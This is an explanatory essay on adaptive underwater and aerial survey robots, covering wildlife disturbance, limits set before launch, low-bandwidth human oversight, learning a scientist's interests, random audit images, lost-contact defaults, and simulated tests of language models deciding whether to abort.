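An empty picture is weak evidence that animals don't use a place. In the Autosub6000 survey, only 0.11% of the downward photographs contained a fish, so a rule that stopped collection only when a fish was in view would have allowed collection in nearly 99.9% of cases. That survey was not in a nodule field, and attached animals are easier to check for than fish, which move around. But the rule, like a penalty based on visible reactions, still ignores animals that the camera doesn't record.

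Limiting the total area or amount removed is safer than deciding what to remove one picture at a time. Leaving whole areas untouched also protects animals that cameras would miss, and it gives biologists a comparison for the collected areas.

### Compared with divers, nets and ships

The usual reply to these concerns is that robots disturb animals less than the methods they replace, and in some cases there is good support for this. The diver in the salmon cage caused a stronger reaction than either robot, and trawls kill most of what they catch. Ships also disturb animals. In Svalbard, some animals had moved away from the research vessel's lights before the lamps on the frame came on.

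Drones can also shorten a visit. Cantu de Leija and colleagues cite a tern colony where a ground count took 12 people four hours, while two people with a drone took about 90 minutes and reached more than 93% of the ground count. Common redshanks reacted most strongly in their analysis, but the study of those birds still concluded that drones disturbed them less than traditional surveys did.

The argument that robots disturb animals less than other methods is strongest when a robot replaces one of those methods, and weaker when it makes extra visits possible. For example, a robot that disturbs a quarter as many fish per hour as a diver will still disturb more in a ten-hour mission than the diver would in two hours.

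A robot on a fixed survey also avoids the diver, the net and most of the ship's noise, so avoiding them doesn't justify pursuit. An adaptive robot should have to compare well with the fixed survey. In the 100-cell example, the adaptive robot caused about 3.8 times as much exposure per minute as the lawnmower survey. To cause no more exposure in total, it would have to collect the data needed to answer the scientists' question in about a quarter of the time.

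## Human oversight when the robot can barely communicate

Limits on where a robot goes and how closely it approaches animals help only if people set them well and notice when the robot does the wrong thing anyway. Before a mission, people can decide what the robot may do. During the mission, they can answer its queries, redirect it or call it back, and afterwards they can study its records. With an AUV, people have to exercise most of their control before launch, because they receive very little of its sensor data while it is submerged.

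### Setting limits before launch

Some limits come from the authorities. McCammon and colleagues surveyed the reefs around St. John under a research and collecting permit from the US National Park Service. Mo-Bjørkelund and colleagues needed no particular permit for their two AUVs in Svalbard, because they worked in Norwegian territorial waters. Where a permit is required, the authority can refuse the project or attach conditions. But the permit covers a plan described before an adaptive robot has chosen its route, so the team has to turn the permission into limits that software can enforce.

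Boundaries are the easiest limits to enforce. In Svalbard the operators defined a box 1,500 m long, 1,500 m wide and 50 m deep. The planner discarded any waypoint outside it before scoring the rest, so no chlorophyll reading, however high, could lead it to choose a target outside the box. The vehicle can still stray out, because its position estimate is only rough between satellite fixes. If the error can reach 50 m, the software boundary should lie at least 50 m inside the real one.

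Bans on actions such as touching coral are harder to enforce because the robot has to recognise the situation. Keeping the enforcement separate from the software that pursues the goal helps. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes an AUV from Britain's National Oceanography Centre with a safety component called the Last Response Engine. It sits between the operator's instructions and the autopilot, so it can also stop an unsafe instruction from a person.

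Abort rules define when a robot must give up, such as when its battery falls below a set level. El Krari, Smith and Fox (2026), in *Marine Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Scheduling to Maximise Scientific Impact*, build such thresholds into software that schedules fleets for the British Antarctic Survey. The software accounts for stronger currents in some areas, and can rerun a plan with a different battery or a longer deployment and display the result for people to check. In computational tests, it scheduled dozens of vehicles in seconds. Scheduling by hand becomes unmanageable as fleets grow.

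Operators can check a scheduled vehicle's route in advance, but with an adaptive robot they have to review how it chooses where to go. The Svalbard team used simulated blooms to set the balance between sampling areas of high chlorophyll and areas of high uncertainty. Such tests can reveal an objective that keeps a robot circling one patch, but not problems that the simulator leaves out. A robot can also spend a day filming the wrong subject without breaking any of its limits.

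### Missions in plain language

Operators are more likely to catch a mistake in a mission if they can read it easily. *Word2Wave* (Chen, Blow and colleagues, 2024) turns spoken or typed English into AUV commands such as move, circle and spiral. A small language model translates the English, and the software draws the route on a map for the operator to confirm. Fifteen people, 12 of them new to AUVs, tried both this system and a commercial interface. On average, they took 2 minutes 37 seconds to program a mission with Word2Wave and 27 minutes with the commercial interface.

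The team also ran missions at sea during field trials in 2024, including a sonar survey of a shipwreck in Delaware Bay, and presented the work at a robotics conference in 2025. The plain-language instructions only defined a route before launch. The vehicle then followed its waypoints and chose no targets of its own.

In tests on unseen instructions, the model got 89% of the commands right. If errors were independent, only 31% of ten-command missions would be entirely correct. The true figure may be higher because errors probably cluster in difficult instructions, but many missions would still need correcting. The operator's review is the only safety check. Typing 75.16° west instead of 75.13° in Delaware Bay moves a waypoint by 2.6 km, which is obvious on a map, but a depth of 70 m instead of 7 m is much easier to miss because the map is two-dimensional.

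*UnderwaterVLA* (2025) uses a model that combines vision and language to direct the robot as it moves. On a real robot, the system identified letters correctly in 51 of 60 trials and reached a requested object in four of five. Five attempts are too few to judge reliability, and the team left open-ocean tests to future work.

Other systems have run only in simulation. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an operator edit a language model's plan, then approve or change each command as the vehicle carries it out. The software first checks whether the vehicle can do the job. When the vehicle could do only part of a mission, the best model was right in all five runs with a list of the mission's requirements and in two of five without it. The typical mistake was overconfidence, such as approving a job that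 needs a manipulator arm for a vehicle without one.

*World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (2026) identifies a related weakness in language models, which can put actions in a sensible order but can't determine how long a command should run or whether the vehicle will drift into an obstacle. Adding a learned model of the vehicle's physics cut the AUV's distance from its goal by about 93%, again in simulation. Plain language makes it easier to state a mission's purpose, but conventional software still has to check the depths, distances and durations.

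### What fits through the link

Approving every command is practical when the vehicle is on a cable. An untethered underwater vehicle usually has to communicate by sound, which is much slower. *NemeSys* (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical acoustic link as less than 10 kilobits per second. *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Girdhar, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives a peak of about 10 kilobits per second over 1 km for its own system, in which a robotic boat stays directly above the AUV to get the best signal. Echoes and noise often reduce the rate well below that peak.

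Suppose the link carries 1 kilobit per second and a compressed image takes up 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits. Sending one image then takes 400 seconds. If the camera takes one image a second, a four-hour mission produces 14,400 images, and the link can send a person only 36 of them. At half a metre per second, the robot travels 200 m in the time it takes to send one image.

| Link | Data rate | Time for a 50-kilobyte image | Time for a 100-bit command |
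|---|---|---|---|
| Slow acoustic link (the example) | 1 kbit/s | 400 s | 0.1 s |
| Peak acoustic rate in the 2019 system | 10 kbit/s | 40 s | 0.01 s |
| Magnetoelectric link cited for NemeSys | 36 kbit/s | 11 s | 0.003 s |

The magnetoelectric link uses a compact antenna to send very-low-frequency signals up to 730 m through the water. The times in the table exclude signal travel time, which for sound is about two-thirds of a second per kilometre.

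Even the slowest of these links can carry a command almost at once, but scientists need images from the robot to decide what to command. An image takes 400,000 bits to send, compared with one bit for a scientist's yes or no about it.

A vehicle at the surface can communicate by satellite, but the connection may be slow. The Svalbard vehicles used an Iridium service with a limit of 340 bytes per message, 20 of which the vehicle's own software used. A 50-kilobyte image would take 157 messages. Surfacing also interrupts the survey, for longer the deeper the robot is working. A vehicle 6,000 m down that rises at 1 m per second takes 100 minutes to reach the surface and another 100 to return.

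A diver can intervene without the communication link, as one did to lock CUREE back onto the barracuda it was tracking, but only in shallow water and while the diver's air lasts.

### Learning what a scientist finds interesting

Because the robot can send so few images, it matters a great deal which ones it sends. In *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020) gave an early account of how a robot could learn a scientist's interests over a low-bandwidth link. They assume that the scientist can look at a picture and say whether it is interesting, but can't write down a rule that engineers could install on the robot.

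They describe the mission as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to model problems in which a robot acts step by step without knowing everything relevant to its choices. Here the robot knows where it has been and what it has photographed, but not what the scientist would think of most of the photographs. At each step it moves a short way and takes an image. Whenever the link is free, it sends one image as a query, and some time later it receives a yes or a no.

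The robot's reward is the number of different interesting images it collects:

R = I(image 1) + I(image 2) + … + I(image t)

where I is 1 if the scientist would find the image interesting and 0 if not. Nobody can calculate R until the scientist has seen every image after the mission, so the robot needs an estimate to plan with. It builds the estimate in two stages.

1. ROST, the topic program that CUREE also uses, describes each image as a mixture of a few visual topics and predicts the mixture at nearby places that the robot hasn't visited.
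2. Logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight per topic, converts the mixture into a probability that the scientist would be interested. The software refits the weights after every answer.

A small number of answers can be enough to fit the formula because each image is described by a few topics instead of millions of pixels. The formula should also get easier to fit as the mission goes on, since the number of answers grows in proportion to the number of images while the number of topics grows only logarithmically.

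To plan, the software generates random routes, adds up the predicted interest along each one, leaves out places already visited, and follows the best. Jamieson and colleagues then compared four ways to choose the next query:

- Random selection picks any image that the scientist hasn't yet labelled.
- Uniform selection sends images at regular intervals.
- Information gain picks the image whose label should do most to reduce uncertainty about similar images.
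- Regret picks the image whose label is expected to improve the robot's route the most.

To compute regret, the software refits the formula and replans the route for each possible answer. Suppose the current best route crosses coral and has a predicted reward of 10. Another route crosses sponges and has a predicted reward of 8, because there is an even chance that the scientist cares about sponges. If the scientist is shown a sponge image, a yes would raise the second route's reward to 14 and a no would lower it to 2. The robot would switch routes after a yes, gaining 4, and stay on the coral after a no, gaining nothing. The expected gain is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. The answer to a seagrass image might be just as uncertain, but if none of the candidate routes crosses seagrass, the expected gain from labeling it is zero.

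### What the 69,120 simulations showed

Jamieson and colleagues tested the four criteria in 69,120 simulated missions. Half of the missions used 30 artificial maps, each 100 cells wide. The other half used a single map based on experts' annotations of a photograph of a Hawaiian reef, combined with 30 invented sets of interests. Each mission lasted 300 steps, and the researchers varied how long an answer took to arrive.

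At every link speed, the robot collected at least as much reward with the regret criterion as with any other, and up to 17% more than with the next-best. The choice of criterion mattered less on the fastest links, where the scientist saw almost every image, and on the slowest, where the robot learned little before the mission ended. Adapting the route at all made a bigger difference than how the robot chose its queries. On very slow links, the robot collected up to 29.7% more reward with adaptive planners than with routes planned in advance, and on fast links up to 230% more.

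However, by the end of a mission, the robot predicted which places the scientist would find interesting with less error when it chose its queries by information gain than when it chose them by regret. This makes sense because a robot using regret asks only questions that could change its route. Regret is therefore the better choice for collecting pictures on the current mission, while information gain should leave a better model for the next mission or for a supervisor who wants to check what the robot has learned.

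All of these results come from simulation, with perfect observations and no error in the robot's movements. The simulated scientist's interests also depended only on topics that the software could already tell apart. A real biologist might care about a difference between two sponges that the topic model treats as identical, and yes-or-no answers would not teach the robot that distinction.

### The robot chooses what its supervisor sees

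A supervisor who sees one image in 400 relies on the robot's software to choose it. If the software chooses images to improve its current plan, the supervisor may never see evidence that the plan has the wrong goal.

Suppose the robot passes many small anemones that the scientist would love to see, but earlier answers about bare rock have led the software to give them only a 2% chance of being interesting. A yes would improve the route by 20, and a no would change nothing. The expected gain from asking about the anemones is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so the robot sends the sponge image first, because its expected gain is 2. The true gain from asking about the anemones would have been 20. The software's mistakenly low estimate prevents the query that would correct it, and more queries chosen the same way may not fix the error. Choosing queries by information gain is unlikely to help either, since it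 also favours images with uncertain predictions.

The operator's answers can also be correct even when the robot has the wrong objective. If the biologists need the average density of fish over the whole reef, an operator could label every image correctly and still train the robot to collect attractive close-ups. The operator can't use a yes or no to report that counting interesting images was a bad idea.

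One option is to reserve part of the link for audit images, which the software draws at random from all the camera's images, regardless of score. These give the supervisor a fair sample of what the robot is seeing. The software should label them as audits so that the supervisor can tell them apart from the robot's queries, which look like a sample of the mission but aren't one.

On a slow link that takes 400 seconds per image, a robot can send 36 images in a four-hour mission. If nine of them are random audits, it loses a quarter of its queries. Those nine audits have a 61% chance of including at least one example of a neglected kind of scene if that scene makes up 10% of the photographs, but only a 9% chance if it makes up 1%. A 95% chance would require 29 random images in the first case, or more than three hours of link time, and 299 in the second, or about 33 hours.

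Jamieson and colleagues didn't test a mixture of regret-based queries and audits. At the link speed with the largest gap, choosing every query at random would have reduced the reward by about 15% or more, so replacing a quarter of the queries with audits should usually reduce it by less. This loss seems acceptable on a first visit to a reef, when the robot's model of the scientist's interests is least reliable. Small previews would reduce the loss. A 5-kilobyte preview takes 40 seconds to send, which allows ten times as many audits, although small animals may be unrecognisable. Audit images can't show places the robot never photographed, so the robot also needs to make random stops to find them.

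### Sending a summary instead of pictures

The robot can also show the supervisor more by sending a map of what it has seen. Girdhar and colleagues did this in 2019 with an earlier version of the topic software. The robot divides the seabed into cells, labels each cell with its most common topic, and sends the result as a small compressed image with one pixel per cell.

A map of a 10 m square of reef with cells 10 cm wide has 10,000 cells. Eight possible labels need three bits per cell, so the whole map takes 30,000 bits without compression. A 1-kilobit-per-second link could carry it in 30 seconds, less than a tenth of the time needed for one photograph. The scientist can request an example picture for any label to find out what it means. The team planned to let scientists then give each label a value, which the robot could use to plan its routes.

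Three settings control how finely the software divides the scene. Depending on their values, it may separate the parts of a coral or group several species that often grow together. Finer maps take more data to send, so the operator can choose between more detail and a shorter transmission. Girdhar and colleagues choose the level of detail by tuning the settings on labelled images from a similar place. The robot then learns the topics at the new site.

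The maps were tested in a simulated mission over real photographs of a 10 m square of coral reef. The robot itself made such maps only in a tank, where it followed a lawnmower pattern over artificial seaweed, stones and a crab.

A scene map would quickly show a supervisor that the robot had spent three hours over one habitat, while a few query images might not. But the map is unreliable for anything the topic model fails to distinguish. If the model groups anemones with bare rock, the map shows rock, and the example picture for that label will probably show rock too. Audit images are useful here because they don't depend on the labels.

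### Redirecting the robot

A supervisor who sees a problem can respond with a very short message. NemeSys, a 14 kg AUV from the University of Florida, accepts new instructions during a mission in packets of 100 bits. Four bits select a pattern, such as a lawnmower, circle or hover, and up to six numbers of eight bits each set details like depth, speed and radius. The remaining bits mark where the message begins and ends and let the software correct up to two errors in the coded part.

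In simulation, Abdullah and colleagues used such commands to lengthen the lines of a shipwreck survey and to switch an inspection from a helix to a square. They report an average delay of less than 50 milliseconds per waypoint, and planning a circle with 36 waypoints took up to 1.62 seconds. That is fast for a vehicle that needed about five seconds to settle at a new depth in the test tank.

None of these tests sent a command through the magnetoelectric link. In the simulation and the tank, the team passed commands straight to the vehicle's software. In freshwater springs, the vehicle ran a script stored on board that stood in for a remote command. The trials support the command format and the vehicle's control, but redirecting NemeSys remotely over a real underwater link remains untested. Because the list of patterns is fixed, an operator can ask for "circle here at 10 m" but not "look for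 more of these". The fixed list also lets software easily check every number against the mission's limits.

Steering a robot continuously over an acoustic link is harder, since each correction arrives late. In *Wireless teleoperation of HSURF artificial fish in complex paths* (2024), an operator steered a robotic fish through acoustic messages. The system could tolerate much longer delays when the fish held its own depth and heading. But the operator could see the fish directly, so the test did not include the delay in sending information back from the fish.

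The Svalbard trial in May 2022 used looser control, which worked at sea. The two AUVs surfaced regularly, sent their readings by satellite and received each other's. A message reporting only chlorophyll could hold data for up to 80 of the grid's 2,250 cells. If more were waiting, the vehicle sent the newest. Between exchanges, each vehicle planned with a slightly different map, a problem that Xu and colleagues consider typical of underwater robot teams.

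On shore, software combined the readings into a map with error bounds. The robots chose their own routes, but the operators used this map to choose where a crewed work boat should take water. The crew filled bottles at 25, 37 and 50 m, where the map predicted high chlorophyll, and at the surface and 17 m, where it predicted little. Laboratory measurements were close to the predictions, though they came from only one sampling station on one day. Including the depths with low predicted chlorophyll made this a better check, because samples from the predicted peak alone couldn't have shown whether the map was wrong about the rest of the water.

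### When contact is lost

Silence is normal for a submerged robot, so the team has to decide what counts as losing contact. Suppose the robot expects a message every 30 minutes and each one has a 10% chance of failing. A robot that surfaces after one missed message will do so unnecessarily about five times a day. If it waits for three missed messages in a row, it will have a false alarm about once every 23 days, but it may go an hour and a half without supervision. Real failures cluster, for instance when a reef blocks the signal, so false alarms would happen more often than once every 23 days.

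A robot that loses contact can reasonably continue unchanged if people have reviewed its route and it can do little harm. The Svalbard vehicles planned on board partly so that a failed satellite exchange wouldn't stop them. Continuing is a worse idea for a robot following animals or learning from a scientist's answers, because nobody can correct it if it goes wrong.

A robot that can barely communicate with its operators should limit its actions. It could stay in the area it has already surveyed, return to fixed survey lines, stop following animals and keep further from them than its disturbance limit requires. It should also take no action that needs approval, so if it asks to break off a piece of coral and gets no answer, it must treat the request as refused.

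Surfacing restores satellite contact and gives the robot a position fix. But it ends the measurements, exposes the robot to boats and wind, and is impossible under ice. Nereid Under Ice, a vehicle that communicates through a hair-thin optical fibre, is designed to return to open water for recovery if the fibre breaks.

The best default for a reef robot in open water is probably to limit its actions after the first missed message and surface after a set period of silence. Under ice or a shipping lane, it should head for a safe recovery point instead. The team should make these choices before launch, while it can still test them.

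A fault is harder to plan for when the robot is out of contact. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026) tested whether language models could decide between continuing and aborting. In 480 simulated trials, a weight inside the vehicle slipped forward and pulled its nose down. The vehicle could manage a 5 mm shift, so the right choice was to continue. A 5 cm shift was more than the elevator, the fin that controls pitch, could correct, so the vehicle needed to drop a weight and float up.

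| Model | Continued after the small shift (cruise / descent) | Aborted after the large shift (cruise / descent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% / 90% | 100% / 33% |
| gpt-oss (20 billion parameters) | 53% / 27% | 93% / 80% |
| Nemotron Nano (12 billion) | 3% / 7% | 97% / 83% |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion) | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

GPT-5.5, the largest model in the test, listed the true cause among its top three in 85–90% of trials. But it chose to continue in two-thirds of the descents that called for an abort, perhaps because pointing downwards is normal during a descent. Gemma aborted every time, which would end many missions needlessly and could strand a vehicle beneath ice.

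A submerged vehicle couldn't reach a model like GPT-5.5, so it would have to run a small model on board. Even that can more than double the idle power use of an efficient long-range AUV. The local models also took 45 to 250 seconds to respond. A vehicle with its nose stuck 30° down could descend about 140 m in 250 seconds at the simulated cruising speed.

Halba and colleagues want conventional software to put the vehicle in a safe state while the model works, and to check critical decisions. In these trials, a simple rule to abort when the elevator stays at its limit would have distinguished the two shifts. A language model could be more useful for faults that no rule anticipates, but the test covered only one kind of fault.

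Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, reach a similar position from their experience of sea trials at NATO's maritime research centre in Italy. They would leave abort logic to conventional software and any change of plan to operators and proven planning tools. Onboard language models could help select the most useful information to transmit. That could make better use of a slow link, but it would also give another piece of software control over what the supervisor sees.

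### After recovery

Once the vehicle is back, the team can copy all 14,400 images and the full log. A biologist can look through the 299 random images, which would have taken 33 hours to send, in about 25 minutes at five seconds each. The biologist can then find the anemones the robot neglected, notice that the objective rewarded the wrong thing, and compare what the robot did with what the operators thought it was doing.

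Logs are harder to read than images. Celi and colleagues describe faults that are ambiguous because several small things go wrong at different times. An instrument may restart, the acoustic link may weaken, and the sonar that measures speed over the seabed may briefly lose the bottom. Someone then has to work out which came first and whether the position estimates are still reliable. The researchers consider this the most promising use for language models, which could assemble a timeline and rank possible causes for a person to check. Their view is based on experience, and they haven't yet measured how much time it would save.

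A review after recovery comes too late for birds that have left their nests or coral that the robot has broken. It also can't supply data the sensors didn't record. But it can improve the next mission, which is sometimes made by another vehicle. Ocean News & Technology's *Deep Venture AUV Reaches Full Ocean Depth In WHOI-JPL Collaboration* (2026) describes an expedition near Bermuda in June 2026, on which an untethered AUV went down about 6,000 m to scout ahead of a dive by the crewed submersible *Alvin*.

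A small reef robot is easy to recover, so several short missions may allow better oversight than one long one. Four one-hour missions give people three chances to review everything the robot has seen and change its objective, but they require three extra recoveries and launches. This is rarely practical for a vehicle 6,000 m down or under ice, so people have to control it mostly through limits set before launch.
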